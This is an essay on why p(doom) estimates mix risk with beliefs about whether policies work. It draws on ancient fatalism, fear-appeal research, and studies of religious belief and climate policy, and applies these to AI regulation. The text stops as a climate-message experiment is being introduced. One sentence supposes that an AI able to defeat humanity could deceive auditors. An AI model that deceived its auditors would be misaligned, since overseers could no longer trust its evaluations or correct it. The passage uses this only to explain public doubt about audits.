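People who follow AI often summarize their views as a single number, "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe. This is a forecast, but people usually don't say what policy they are assuming. The number could be the risk if companies carry on as they are, the risk if governments do what the speaker recommends, or an average over everything governments might do. "Doom" is ambiguous too, since some people mean only extinction and others include a permanent loss of human control.

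Suppose that p(doom) is an average, and that the only policy in question is a halt to development. It is then the chance of a halt times the risk with a halt, plus the chance of no halt times the risk without one. Three imagined people can arrive at the same figure from very different beliefs:

| Person | Chance of a halt | Risk with a halt | Risk without a halt | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
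| Ben | 50% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Chloe | 75% | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Ana and Chloe both think the risk of catastrophe is 80%. Ana thinks a halt would achieve nothing, so she has no reason to vote for one, while Chloe thinks it would remove the risk. A survey that measured only p(doom) would record the same answer for both.

People can also agree about the dangers of AI and still give very different p(doom) figures. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 5% with a halt and 80% without one. If one thinks a halt is 90% likely and the other thinks it is 10% likely, their p(doom) figures will be 12.5% and 72.5%, although they disagree only about whether a halt is politically likely. The more optimistic researcher may be counting on the public to take warnings about AI seriously, in which case a low p(doom) is not a reason to ignore those warnings.

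A survey could avoid much of this confusion by asking each person for two figures, the risk if a measure is adopted and the risk if it is not. The difference is the measure's response efficacy, or how much that person believes it would reduce the risk. For a halt, the difference is zero for Ana, 40 points for Ben and 80 points for Chloe.

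## Fatalism and the argument that action is pointless

Ana puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% with or without a halt. She may think that something else, such as strict safety standards, would reduce it, or she may be a fatalist and think that nothing would. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether fatalism is a good reason to do nothing, usually using a sick person as the example.

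### The Idle Argument

The Idle Argument, or Lazy Argument, appears in Cicero's *On Fate*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If you are fated to recover from your illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

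The same argument can be made about any danger. With AI in place of the illness and a safety law in place of the doctor, the conclusion is that passing the law is pointless.

Ancient philosophers had an argument for premise 3, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* traces back to Aristotle. The argument is that every statement is either true or false, including "you will recover". If that statement is true, it was already true ten thousand years ago, and nobody can change the past. On the usual reading, Aristotle answered that statements about an open future are not yet true or false. Carneades, a later sceptic, answered that a prediction can be true all along without causing anything. Suppose somebody said in 2020 that a certain patient would not die of cancer, and the patient then had treatment and lived to be 100. The prediction was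 true, but the treatment cured the patient. Similarly, a correct prediction of an AI catastrophe would not show that nobody could have stopped it.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, accepted premise 3 because he thought everything is fated, but he rejected the other two premises. Some outcomes are "simple", meaning they will happen whatever anyone does. For example, you will die one day because you are mortal. Other outcomes are "conjoined" with the events that bring them about. Laius could not have been fated to father Oedipus whether or not he slept with Jocasta, and nobody can be fated to wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. If you are going to recover because a doctor treats you, you are also fated to call the doctor. Chrysippus called such events "co-fated". It is still true that you would have died without the doctor.

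The Stoics argued that even if fate settles whether I call the doctor, I still need to decide, because my decision is part of what brings about the call. Similarly, someone who accepts a job offer after careful thought might not have accepted it without thinking. Carneades was unconvinced because he held that an action is in our power only if we could have done otherwise. His disagreement with the Stoics is about free will, and the Idle Argument fails whichever side is right, since a doctor can cure a patient who has no free will.

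We cannot tell from Chrysippus's reply which outcomes are simple. If an asteroid too large to deflect were heading for the Earth, passing a law to prevent the impact would be pointless. A fatalist about AI therefore needs some reason to think that extinction is more like mortality than like a treatable illness. They might argue that so many companies and countries will be able to build dangerous AI that no agreement could restrain them all. Evidence about politics and technology could support or undermine this claim, but the premise that "what will be, will be" adds no support for it.

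### Beliefs that resemble fatalism

People can be pessimistic, or think that AI is very risky, without being fatalistic. A pessimist expects things to go badly but may still think that the right measure would help, just as a patient who expects to die can sensibly take a drug that gives her a one in ten chance of living. A high estimate of one risk also differs from pessimism, because somebody can be cheerful about the future in general and still think that AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

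Distrust of government is harder to tell apart from fatalism. A man might think that audits would catch dangerous models if honest people ran them, but that officials will be lenient with the companies. Asked about an audit law, he will say that it won't make any difference, as will a fatalist. A pollster could separate them by asking about the same audits under a body that the man trusts, which should change his answer but not the fatalist's.

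There are also confident fatalists, who think that all will be well whatever anyone does. They accept something like the first premise of the Idle Argument and are sure that they are fated to recover. Unlike ordinary optimists, who may expect AI to turn out well because governments will pass sensible rules, confident fatalists think the rules are irrelevant. Confident and gloomy fatalists would score at opposite ends of a survey about fear, although neither group has any reason to support a safety law.

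### When alarm raises support and when it lowers it

A simple model shows how these beliefs could affect policy support. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe a person expects without a policy, *e* the share of that risk they think the policy would remove, and *V* the value they place on avoiding the catastrophe. The policy's expected benefit to them is *p* × *e* × *V*, and they have reason to support it if this outweighs the policy's drawbacks. Response efficacy is *e* when measured as the share of risk removed, and *p* × *e* when measured as the reduction in percentage points.

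A fatalist believes *e* is zero for every policy, so the product is zero however large *p* and *V* are. Making a fatalist more afraid of AI therefore gives them no more reason to support a rule. Someone who merely doubts that a policy will work may still have reason to support it. If *p* is 20% and *e* is only 1%, the policy cuts the risk by 0.2 percentage points. A person who thinks a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the cost of the policy should support it, because the expected benefit is 0.2% of a thousand, or twice the cost.

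Suppose a woman starts with a *p* of 20% and an *e* of 50% for some safety rule. She thinks the rule would cut the risk by 10 points, from 20% to 10%. Then she reads an article arguing that superhuman AI is coming soon and will outwit anyone who tries to control it. Her *p* rises to 60% and her *e* falls to 10%. She now thinks the rule would cut the risk by only 6 points, from 60% to 54%, so she has less reason to support it even though her estimate of the danger has tripled.

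Whether she changes her mind depends on how large the rule's downsides are. If *V* is 100 and the downsides are 8 on the same scale, she will go from supporting the rule to opposing it. If they are 2, she will support it both before and after, and a survey will show no change.

A different article might be just as alarming but leave *e* at 50%, perhaps because it explains how the rule would work. The gain then rises from 10 points to 30, so alarm strengthens her support. Because *p* has tripled, the article would reduce her reason to support the rule only if *e* fell below a third of its original value, or about 17%.

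People who are already alarmed have less room for their *p* to rise. If a man's *p* rises from 60% to 90%, it grows by only half, and a fall in *e* from 50% to 30% is enough to reduce his gain from 30 points to 27. With the same fall in *e*, the woman's gain would still have risen from 10 points to 18. So if a doom message lowers everyone's *e* by the same amount, it is most likely to backfire among people who already think doom is likely.

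There is reason to expect *p* and *e* to move in opposite directions for AI. An AI that could defeat humanity could presumably also deceive an auditor, so a reader who becomes convinced of its power may lose faith in audits. That doubt applies less clearly to a halt, which would come before anyone built such a system. The reader might switch from supporting audits to supporting a halt, and a survey that covered only audits would make them appear to have given up.

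### Witte's model of fear

Few people multiply probabilities when they read the news. The model's psychological counterpart is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. It describes how people respond to fear appeals, which are messages that try to frighten people into changes such as giving up smoking.

According to Witte, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems serious enough, they then judge whether they can do anything about it. That judgment combines response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action works, with self-efficacy, the belief that they can carry it out. For example, a smoker may be sure that quitting prevents cancer but also sure that he could never quit.

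In Witte's model, people who see both a threat and a good way to avoid it try to control the danger, while those who see a threat but no remedy try to control their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the threat or resent the message. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving*, a study that applies the model, gives the example of drivers who persuade themselves that they can text safely.

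If this is right, a frightened person may say the risk is low. Someone who has just read that AI is unstoppable might decide that the scientists are exaggerating, and would then give the same survey answers as someone who had never worried about AI.

Witte's model and *p* × *e* × *V* make different predictions about people who think a remedy is poor. Suppose *e* stays at 10% while *p* rises from 20% to 60%. The gain from the policy rises from 2 percentage points to 6, so a consistent person should be more inclined to support it. Under Witte's model, the person has become more afraid but no more hopeful about the remedy, so their support should not rise and might fall.

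### What experiments on fear appeals have found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis of experiments that compared a frightening message with a milder one or none. It covered 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of people who saw the frightening message scored above the comparison group's average, rather than the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

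Tannenbaum and colleagues tested two claims about fear appeals that do not assure people that the recommended action works, or that they can do it. The weaker claim is that these appeals have less effect, and the stronger claim is that they backfire. The results supported only the weaker claim. The effect was 0.43 with such an assurance and 0.21 without it, which was still clearly above zero. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average.

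Very frightening messages did no better or worse than moderately frightening ones, though this comparison is based on only 21 samples. Fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people need to do only once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a lasting habit. They might therefore suit a campaign that asks for a signature or a vote, but most of the experiments studied other kinds of action.

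An average can hide large differences between experiments. In one by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had a large effect on people's intentions when it offered a good remedy (high efficacy, 0.81) and almost no effect when it didn't (low efficacy, −0.01). Even in this experiment, the low-efficacy message did not backfire.

One weakness of comparing 0.43 with 0.21 is that the figures come mostly from different experiments, which also differed in topic and audience. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, partly dealt with this by looking separately at experiments that randomly varied the information about efficacy. In those 19 comparisons, frightening messages with positive information about efficacy did much better than those without it, by 0.79 standard deviations. This is stronger evidence that efficacy matters, although only 2,166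 people took part.

In their main analysis of 158 comparisons, Bigsby and Albarracín also separated response efficacy (whether the recommended action works) from self-efficacy (whether people can take it). Frightening messages had an effect of 0.35 if they stated that the action works, and 0.18 if they gave no information about this. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no detectable difference. For AI, this suggests that a campaigner should explain why a safety rule would reduce the danger before telling people how easy it is to sign a petition. But we should be cautious about dismissing self-efficacy, because people can't regulate AI on their own the way they can get a vaccine.

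The predicted backfire may not have appeared because it doesn't exist, but these experiments were also poorly suited to finding it. Tannenbaum and colleagues define fear appeals as messages about the harm that people will suffer if they do not follow a recommendation. The results therefore don't show how people respond when they read that a catastrophe is coming and nothing can be done.

Leaving out a statement that a remedy works is also different from persuading people that it doesn't. Most smokers, for example, already know that quitting is good for them. Bigsby and Albarracín found only 17 comparisons in which the message cast doubt on the recommended action, and the doubt could be mild. One message warned that people can still catch HIV while using a condom, which is a much weaker claim than that condoms are useless. The average effect of these messages was 0.23, with no sign that they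 backfired, but the researchers thought there were too few comparisons to support a conclusion. Experimenters may avoid such messages because many consider it unethical to discourage people from protecting themselves.

This may explain why experts still disagree. *Appeals* (2022), an entry in an encyclopedia of health communication, concludes that fear appeals work only when *perceived* efficacy is high. By that account, a message could still work without mentioning efficacy if its audience already believed in the remedy. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Allen reported that strong fear appeals with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses. Defensiveness could weaken a message's effect without reversing it, which would fit the later results.

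Most people are less familiar with the remedies for AI risk than with condoms or vaccines, so fewer will already believe the remedies work when they see a message about AI. A fear appeal about AI that never explains what an audit does may therefore leave perceived efficacy much lower than an anti-smoking advert would. Experiments with climate and AI messages are more relevant here than those with health messages, particularly the ones that measured efficacy directly.

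The effect may also depend on the topic. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied concerned health. The effect was 0.55 for cancer but 0.06 for environmental and social problems, which are more like AI risk because no individual can solve them. The 0.06 figure comes from only 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for a similar category, so the size of any difference between topics is uncertain.

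Most of these experiments also provide little evidence about political action. In *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study adding a fear appeal to the information made no difference. If it is hard to get people vaccinated by frightening them, it may be at least as hard to get them to write to their representatives that way.

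### How people say they respond to threats to humanity

Experimenters usually study dangers to individuals, but Randle and Eckersley (2015) asked about dangers to everyone in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*. They surveyed 2,073 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia in early 2013. Of these, 24% put the chance of human extinction within 100 years at 50% or higher, and 54% said the same about the end of our existing way of life.

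Randle and Eckersley distinguished three responses to such fears: nihilism (a loss of belief in any social or moral order), fundamentalism (a retreat into certainty) and activism (an attempt to transform society's beliefs). They wrote a strong and a weak statement for each. The table shows the share who agreed, both in the whole sample and by how likely people thought extinction was.

| Statement, in brief | Everyone | Extinction risk below 50% | Extinction risk 50% or higher |
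|---|---|---|---|
| Strong nihilism: the future looks grim, so we must look after our own | 48% | 44% | 60% |
| Weak nihilism: enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 34% | 32% | 38% |
| Strong fundamentalism: the world faces a final conflict between good and evil | 36% | 29% | 58% |
| Weak fundamentalism: solving global problems requires a return to traditional religion | 35% | 31% | 47% |
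| Strong activism: a better future requires a new worldview and way of life | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Weak activism: hope lies with a global movement for peace, fairness and sustainability | 68% | 69% | 65% |

People could agree with any number of statements, and since 78% and 48% add up to 126%, at least a quarter of the sample must have agreed with both the strong activist and the strong nihilist statements. Many people evidently see no conflict between looking after their families and wanting the world to change.

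People who thought extinction likely were more inclined than others to agree with the nihilist and fundamentalist statements, but about equally inclined to agree with the activist ones. Taken at face value, this counts against the simple predictions that expecting doom makes people give up or makes them demand protection. The first would have lowered agreement with the activist statements, and the second would have raised it.

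However, the activist statements are a weak test. They are so easy to agree with that most people accept them whatever they think of the future, and they don't mention any policy or sacrifice. Even a fatalist can agree that a better future would require a new way of life while believing that no such change will happen.

The 48% who agreed with strong nihilism are not all fatalists either. None of the six statements is about whether people can prevent a catastrophe. The strong nihilist statement also begins with the claim that the future looks grim, so people who expect extinction are bound to agree with half of it. Agreement with the weak version, which lacks that claim, was only 6 points higher among people who thought extinction likely. A confident fatalist, who sees nothing to worry about, could also agree with the weak version.

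In *Many fear the worst for humanity*, a news article written with Eckersley, Randle suggests that losing hope may erode people's faith in social institutions, especially government. If so, pessimism could reduce support for AI rules by lowering *e* for anything a government has to enforce. This is a conjecture, since the questions that Randle and Eckersley published do not cover trust in government or AI. Their list of 23 global concerns includes online bullying, social networking and oil running out, but not AI.

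## Belief in divine control and support for climate policy

Divine control is the belief that God, not humanity, decides the future of the Earth. It is a likely source of fatalism, because people who believe this may think that no law can change what God has decided. Researchers have studied it mostly by asking Americans about climate change. *How Religion Intersects With Americans' Views on the Environment* (Alper, 2022) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,156 adults. Among the highly religious (people who pray daily, attend services at least weekly and call religion very important in their lives), 42% considered climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 72% of the least religious.

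Among Americans with a religion, 80% agreed that God gave humans a duty to protect and care for the Earth. Evangelical Protestants were even more likely to agree, at 86%, so indifference to nature does not explain the gap.

There are three main rival explanations for believers' opposition to climate policy. The first is a shortened future, meaning that believers expect the world to end before climate policy can bring benefits. The second is divine control, meaning that they think the climate is up to God. The third is political identity, meaning that they oppose climate policy because their political camp does, and their theology matters little. Belief in a shortened future or divine control might also turn people against AI safety rules. Political identity would do so only if the parties divided over AI as they have over the climate.

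### A shortened future

Many climate policies cost money now and prevent damage decades later, so they are worth less to someone who doubts that anybody will be around to benefit. Suppose a law would prevent a disaster 50 years from now. A person who thinks the world has a 5% chance of ending in any given year would give it only about an 8% chance of lasting that long. If the yearly chance is 1%, the figure is about 61%, and if it is 0.1%, about 95%. This person need not be a fatalist, since they may agree that the law would work if the world lasted.

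In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) argued that people with a shorter "shadow of the future" resist climate policies. They used the 2007 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, in which Americans rated their support for government action on global warming on a four-point scale. In the same survey, 56% said they believed in the Second Coming of Jesus. HuffPost's *Climate Change Study* reports that believers were more than 12 percentage points less likely to agree strongly that the government should act, and more than 10 points more likely to disagree.

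Those figures adjust for political ideology, belief in the authority of the Bible, demographic factors and scepticism about climate change. Barker and Bearce had no direct measure of scepticism, so they used distrust of the media as a substitute. Nature World News (2013) reports that the effect increased "by almost 20 percent" when the analysis left out party, ideology and media distrust. This could mean a rise from 12 points to about 14 or to almost 20. Either way, politics accounted for some of the raw difference between believers and everyone else.

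The main problem is that the survey measured whether people believed Jesus would return "someday", as most American Christians do, and not how soon they expected him. In 2022, 55% of American adults expected Jesus to return someday, but only 10% thought he definitely or probably would in their lifetime, according to a Pew Research Center article on belief in the end times. Among evangelicals, the figures were 92% and 21%.

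If the national proportions were similar in 2007, fewer than one in five of Barker and Bearce's believers expected Jesus to return within their lifetime. For those people alone to lower the average by 12 points, strong support among them would have had to fall by 66 points, which is implausible. But another 27% of adults told Pew they were not sure whether Jesus would return in their lifetime, and they might discount the distant future too. If they reacted as strongly as the 10% who expected him to, a fall of 18 points in both groups would be enough. So the objection does not rule out a shortened future as the explanation, but the 12 points could instead reflect some other feature of conservative Christianity.

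Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, apparently by the religious studies scholar Robin Veldman, raises a second problem. Respondents rated a single statement that global warming requires immediate government action to prevent "environmental devastation and catastrophic loss of life". They could reject it because they doubted global warming, distrusted the government, saw no urgency, or disliked the talk of catastrophe.

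The article draws on 14 months of interviews and focus groups with conservative Christians, who gave several of these reasons. One participant, "Linda", wanted the government to stay out of it because "they screw everything up". In all nine focus groups, people had the impression that scientists were predicting an apocalyptic end to the world. They rejected this because they thought only the Bible foretells how the world will end. Someone with that view might reject a statement about catastrophe but still support a modest climate policy. Similarly, a poll that asks about rules to prevent human extinction from AI could miss support from people who reject the idea of extinction but would accept some rules.

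### What believers say about waiting for the end

Some people in the fieldwork did fit the theory. At a small-town Pentecostal church, the pastor told the congregation that the Rapture was near, and several members treated environmental damage as part of the plan. "Julie" did not want polar bears to die, but thought that the world was "coming to an end like it's supposed to" and that research money would be wasted. "Sarah" expressed fatalism as well as a short time horizon when she said "we can't stop it". She might have opposed spending the money even if she had thought the end was 200 years away.

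Most participants did not reason like this. They expected Jesus to return, but they had bank accounts, sent their children to college and said that Christians should look after the world in the meantime. Few did much for the environment themselves beyond recycling, but the same is true of many people with no religion.

In Lohr's *The Gospel of Climate Change Skepticism*, an interview about Veldman's book *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism*, Veldman distinguishes "hot" from "cool" millennialists. Hot millennialists watch for signs of the end and feel hopeful about it, while cool millennialists believe that Christ will return but that nobody can predict when. One man said, "we live like he's coming today, but plan like he's coming tomorrow". Veldman found that the cool group was much larger, and she met very few people who were enthusiastic about climate change as a sign of the end.

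Focus groups cannot show how common a view is nationally, and participants may have given the researcher the answers they thought a good Christian should give. But the finding fits Pew figures showing that few Americans expect Jesus to return in their lifetime.

*Divine attribution?* (Djupe and Burge, 2022) used a better measure of whether people expect the world to end soon. In a telephone survey in late 2012, the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) asked 1,018 American adults whether the end of the world "as predicted in the Book of Revelation" would happen in their lifetime, and 13% agreed. Taken alone, this belief was associated with opposing more US government action on climate change, as Barker and Bearce would expect, but the association disappeared once Djupe and Burge added other religious beliefs to the model.

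Only about 130 people in the sample expected the end in their lifetime, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. Djupe and Burge did find that, among people who thought the weather was becoming more extreme, end-times believers were very slightly less likely to agree completely that the government should do more. They may have taken extreme weather as a sign of the end, though the survey had no question about their reasons.

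### Divine control

In Djupe and Burge's model, beliefs about God's role in the world displaced end-times beliefs as a predictor of climate views. Their measure combined three statements: that God controls all events, that he punishes countries for their political choices, and that he sends natural disasters as signs. People who agreed with these statements were more opposed to government action on the climate, even after controls for party, race, education, gender and region.

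Djupe and Burge then added beliefs about whether humans are changing the climate and whether the weather is getting more extreme. With these included, the effect of the beliefs about God disappeared too. Being evangelical still had an effect, but it shifted the probability of a given answer by only 5 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for believing that humans are responsible and 17 for believing that the weather is getting more extreme.

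Evangelicals answered differently from others only when they did not think humans were changing the climate. In that group, they were 11 points more likely than others to disagree completely that the government should do more about climate change, and 8 points less likely to agree completely. Djupe and Burge conclude that religion affects opinion on climate policy mainly among people who reject the scientific account.

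They may have controlled for too much, however. Someone who believes that God controls everything may doubt that humans could change the climate, and so see no need for a policy. In that case, controlling for belief in a human cause hides part of the effect of religion. In the same survey, a majority blamed humans for climate change only among people who strongly disagreed with the statements about God. This is consistent with belief in divine control affecting policy support by changing what people think causes climate change, but also with politics shaping both beliefs.

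An experiment can help to tell these explanations apart. *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth’s Future Saps Their Concern* describes one by John Kane and Samuel Perry (NYU School of Professional Studies, *John Kane on the Link Between Religious Beliefs and Climate Change Attitudes*, 2024). They began with a PRRI survey of over 5,300 Americans. People who agreed more strongly that God would not let humans destroy the Earth were less likely to see climate change as a major crisis, to think that humans cause it, or to support policies against it. This held after controlling for religious, political and demographic characteristics.

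Kane and Perry then recruited over 3,300 American adults and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group read an invented article reporting a consensus among religious scholars that God, not humans, controls the Earth's future. Another read an almost identical article in which the consensus was that humans do. The third read nothing.

Compared with people who read that humans were in control, those who read that God was in control were less likely to:

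- believe that climate change is a major problem or crisis
- believe that it must be addressed by changing policy
- request information about the climate from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that studies the weather and oceans

All three differences were statistically significant, though not necessarily large. The third is the most unusual because it concerns whether people asked for information, which is a behavior rather than a reported opinion. Asking is still very different from taking political action, and someone already convinced about climate change might not want a leaflet.

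The "humans are in control" article had a stronger effect than the "God is in control" article, and comparing the two articles adds their effects together. In a hypothetical example, 60% of people who read no article consider climate change a crisis, compared with 58% of those who read that God is in control and 66% of those who read that humans are. The gap between the two articles is then 8 points, but only 2 of them come from the article about God. The experiment is therefore better evidence that telling people that humans are in control raises concern than that telling them that God is lowers it.

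This imbalance has several possible causes. Many participants may already have believed that God is in control, so the article added nothing new. Atheists had no reason to care what religious scholars think about God, but the other article could still remind them that people are responsible for the planet. Kane and Perry suggest that the message about God would be more persuasive coming from a pastor. If so, the experiment understates the effect the message would have in a church. But they tested only the effect of reading a single article once, and that effect may not have lasted.

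People's answers to survey questions about religion are less stable than they look, which makes it less surprising that a short article could alter such a basic belief. In the 2012 PRRI survey, interviewers read two statements and asked people to choose one. The first said God gave humans the right to use the planet's resources, and the other said he gave them the task of living responsibly with those resources. When interviewers read the statement about rights first, 21% chose it, compared with 55% when they read it second. Among evangelicals, the share rose less, from 28.5% to 38.4%.

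### Two ways to leave it to God

"God is in control" can mean that God will prevent a disaster or that God has planned one. In 2017, the Republican congressman Tim Walberg told voters he was confident that God could take care of climate change "if there's a real problem". His view is close to the confident kind of fatalism. Julie and Sarah, by contrast, expected the damage and thought nobody could stop it.

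In the model *p* × *e* × *V*, Walberg's view lowers *p*, the risk of catastrophe without the policy. Julie and Sarah's view lowers *e*, the share of that risk the policy would remove. Both views give people less reason to support a climate law, but only Walberg's makes them less worried.

The PRRI statement that God would not let humans destroy the Earth measures the reassuring version of this belief. The article in the experiment could be read either way, but it made people less concerned, which suggests that many found it reassuring. Neither study shows how many believers expect a disaster and are resigned to it.

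Pew asked people who were not very worried about the climate why they weren't. According to Alper, 29% of all evangelicals said climate change is not a serious problem because God is in control of it. That is about three quarters of the 38% of evangelicals who said it was not a serious problem. Slightly more said there were bigger problems in the world, and people could give several reasons. Some may have picked a religious reason for an opinion they already held on political grounds.

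### Political identity

Republicans and Democrats disagree about climate change far more than religious groups do. The table shows the share of Americans in the Pew survey who called it an extremely or very serious problem. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Group | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Protestants | 17% | 78% |
| People with no religion | 34% | 86% |
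| All adults | 25% | 83% |

Evangelical Democrats are much closer to Democrats with no religion than to evangelical Republicans in their level of concern. Alper also estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant, including age, gender, education, race and income. Republicans were 54 percentage points less likely than Democrats to be concerned. Evangelicals were only 5 points less likely than people with no religion, and the highly religious were 10 points less likely than the least religious.

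The figures for end-times belief are harder to interpret because Alper reports them without such controls. Of people who thought humanity was living in the end times, 51% were concerned about the climate, compared with 62% of those who did not. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to hold the belief, so party probably explains part of this 11-point gap. Party could explain the whole gap only if the share of Republicans were about 19 points higher among end-times believers than among everyone else.

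Concern was lowest, at 40%, among the 14% of Americans whom Pew classed as premillennialists. They believe that we are living in the end times and that the world will get worse until Jesus returns. We calculate from these figures that about 57% of the other end-times believers were concerned, only 5 points below people who did not think the end times had come. The belief that things must get worse may therefore matter more than the belief that the end is near. Even so, two thirds of premillennialists said that climate change was at least a somewhat serious problem.

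Black Protestants are the clearest counterexample to the idea that people who expect the world to end soon worry less about climate change. In the historically Black churches, 76% of members believe we are living in the end times, compared with 63% of evangelicals. The two groups are about equally likely to expect Jesus to return in their lifetime (22% and 21%). But 68% of members of the Black churches are very concerned about climate change, compared with 34% of evangelicals. Evangelicals are more likely to expect the world to deteriorate before Jesus returns (44% against 27%), which might explain part of the difference. Party affiliation is a more obvious explanation, since most Black Americans vote for Democrats.

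*An (Un)Holy Trinity*, a study of distress about climate change, supports the same conclusion. Among its 1,153 participants, people who believed in God were less distressed than non-believers on most of its eight measures. On one measure of concern, believers averaged 3.01 and non-believers 3.27. After adjusting for left–right political orientation, the averages were 3.10 and 3.15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study measured distress rather than policy support, but if believing that God controls the climate made people oppose climate policy, it would probably also make them less distressed about climate change.

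These results do not explain why evangelicals came to share the Republican position. Veldman, who did most of the fieldwork in 2011 and 2012, traces this shift to what the sociologist Christian Smith and colleagues call an "embattled mentality". From the 1960s, many evangelicals felt that secular society was pushing them out of public life, for example when the Supreme Court ended official prayers in public schools. Their leaders allied with the Republican Party, and through it with free-market campaigners who opposed environmental regulation. Evangelicals came to associate environmentalism with the liberal and secular side.

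In 2006, some evangelicals launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative to win support for climate legislation, and journalists began to write that evangelicals were going green. Free-market think tanks pressed their allies on the Christian Right to push back, and they did. According to Veldman, evangelicals had always been slightly more sceptical about climate change than other Americans, but scepticism became their normal view only after this backlash.

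The timing of the change in opinion is a good argument against a purely theological explanation. Evangelicals expected the Second Coming long before 2006, and a belief that stayed much the same cannot by itself explain a sudden change. The belief could still have made evangelicals more receptive to the campaign against the legislation.

Veldman does not think politics can replace religion as the explanation. Christian broadcasters used the idea of divine control to make a political case, telling their audiences that climate campaigners were arrogantly denying God's control of the world. Veldman told Grist, an environmental news site, that being evangelical and politically conservative are too closely connected for anyone to say that "all of this politics is not religion". If so, the 5-point effect of being evangelical is too low an estimate of religion's effect, because some of the 54-point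 effect of party also comes from religion.

### Why expecting the end soon can raise support

Billet's team found in 2026 that people who thought the end of the world was near were more willing to support extreme action against global risks, while those who thought God would cause it were less willing. The finding about nearness seems to contradict Barker and Bearce, most likely because the two studies measured different beliefs.

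The question whether Jesus will return someday is about God's plan, not timing. Djupe and Burge did ask about timing, but only for the end predicted in Revelation. An atheist who expected a nuclear war next year would have answered no to both questions, but would have scored high on Billet's scale of how near people think the end is. When researchers measure nearness and divine causation separately, the negative link is with divine causation. Barker and Bearce may have found a real effect of religious belief but attributed it to the wrong part of that belief.

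The outcomes also differed. Someone who expects the world to end within 20 years has little reason to pay for a sea wall that will be useful in 50, but may still want drastic action to prevent a war next year. So the 2026 result is evidence against the general claim that people who expect the world to end stop caring about danger, though they may still care less about slow problems. The results Petrova describes cannot test this because they combine slow and sudden dangers.

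Of the three explanations for who opposes climate policy, political identity fits the evidence best. Party has by far the largest effect, and it accounts for the concern among Black Protestants and the change after 2006, which the other two explanations do not. Belief in divine control is the second-best explanation. Its effect is probably smaller, but Kane and Perry's experiment is some evidence that it influences opinion rather than merely correlating with it. Expecting a shortened future is the weakest explanation, because its effect disappeared when Djupe and Burge controlled for other religious beliefs, and because few Americans firmly expect the end in their lifetime.

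### What would have to be true of AI

Belief in divine control could lower support for AI safety rules only if believers applied it to AI, which they might not do. A person may be sure that God would not let humans destroy the Earth, but not that he would stop them from building an AI that killed most people and left the planet intact. The broader belief that the world will end only when God decides would apply as easily to AI as to the climate.

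Believers in divine control would also have to account for the fact that people make AI. PRRI's *The Faith Factor in Climate Change* found that 61% of Americans think human activity is the main cause of climate change, which leaves a large minority who can regard it as natural or as God's doing. If religion matters only among people who reject a human cause, as Djupe and Burge found for evangelicals, it should matter less for AI. But people can still deny that AI could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and religious differences might appear among those who do.

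The most effective message in Kane and Perry's experiment, that humans control the Earth's future, might have the opposite effect if it were about AI. People who read that message can infer that humans could ruin the climate, and become more worried. But the main fear about advanced AI is that humans will lose control of it, so someone who reads that humans are in control may conclude that there is no danger, or that it is up to humans to prevent it. A new experiment would need to measure both how likely people think a catastrophe is and how much they think a rule would help.

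Believing that the world will end soon should affect support for AI policy less than support for climate policy, unless people think the dangers of AI are also decades away. A person who gives the world a 5% chance of ending each year thinks there is only an 8% chance that it will last 50 years, but a 77% chance that it will last five. If they expect dangerous AI within five years, their religious beliefs about when the world will end give them little reason to oppose an audit law. They would have more reason to oppose a measure whose benefits come slowly, such as training a generation of AI safety researchers.

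Political identity would affect support for AI regulation as it affects support for climate policy only if Republicans and Democrats became similarly divided over AI. Evangelical opinion hardened against climate policy after religious leaders and their political allies campaigned against it, so evangelicals' views on AI may depend on whether the same people campaign against AI regulation. The embattled mentality could also increase support for regulation if evangelicals come to see AI companies, rather than regulators, as the secular elite that threatens them.

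## Fear and hopelessness in climate messages

People who doubt that God controls the climate can still give up on protecting it if they come to think nobody can stop the damage. Climate campaigners disagree about whether frightening messages have this effect, and they often treat fear, dread and hopelessness as the same thing. People can feel fear about a danger they expect to escape. Dread is more intense and comes with a sense that the danger is inevitable. The belief that it is too late to act is fatalism about the climate rather than an emotion, and a person can hold it calmly.

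All the evidence below concerns climate change or nuclear war, so any lesson for AI is an inference.

### A doom message in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran one of the largest experiments on climate messages. In 2022 and 2023, they randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Each group had about 5,000 people.
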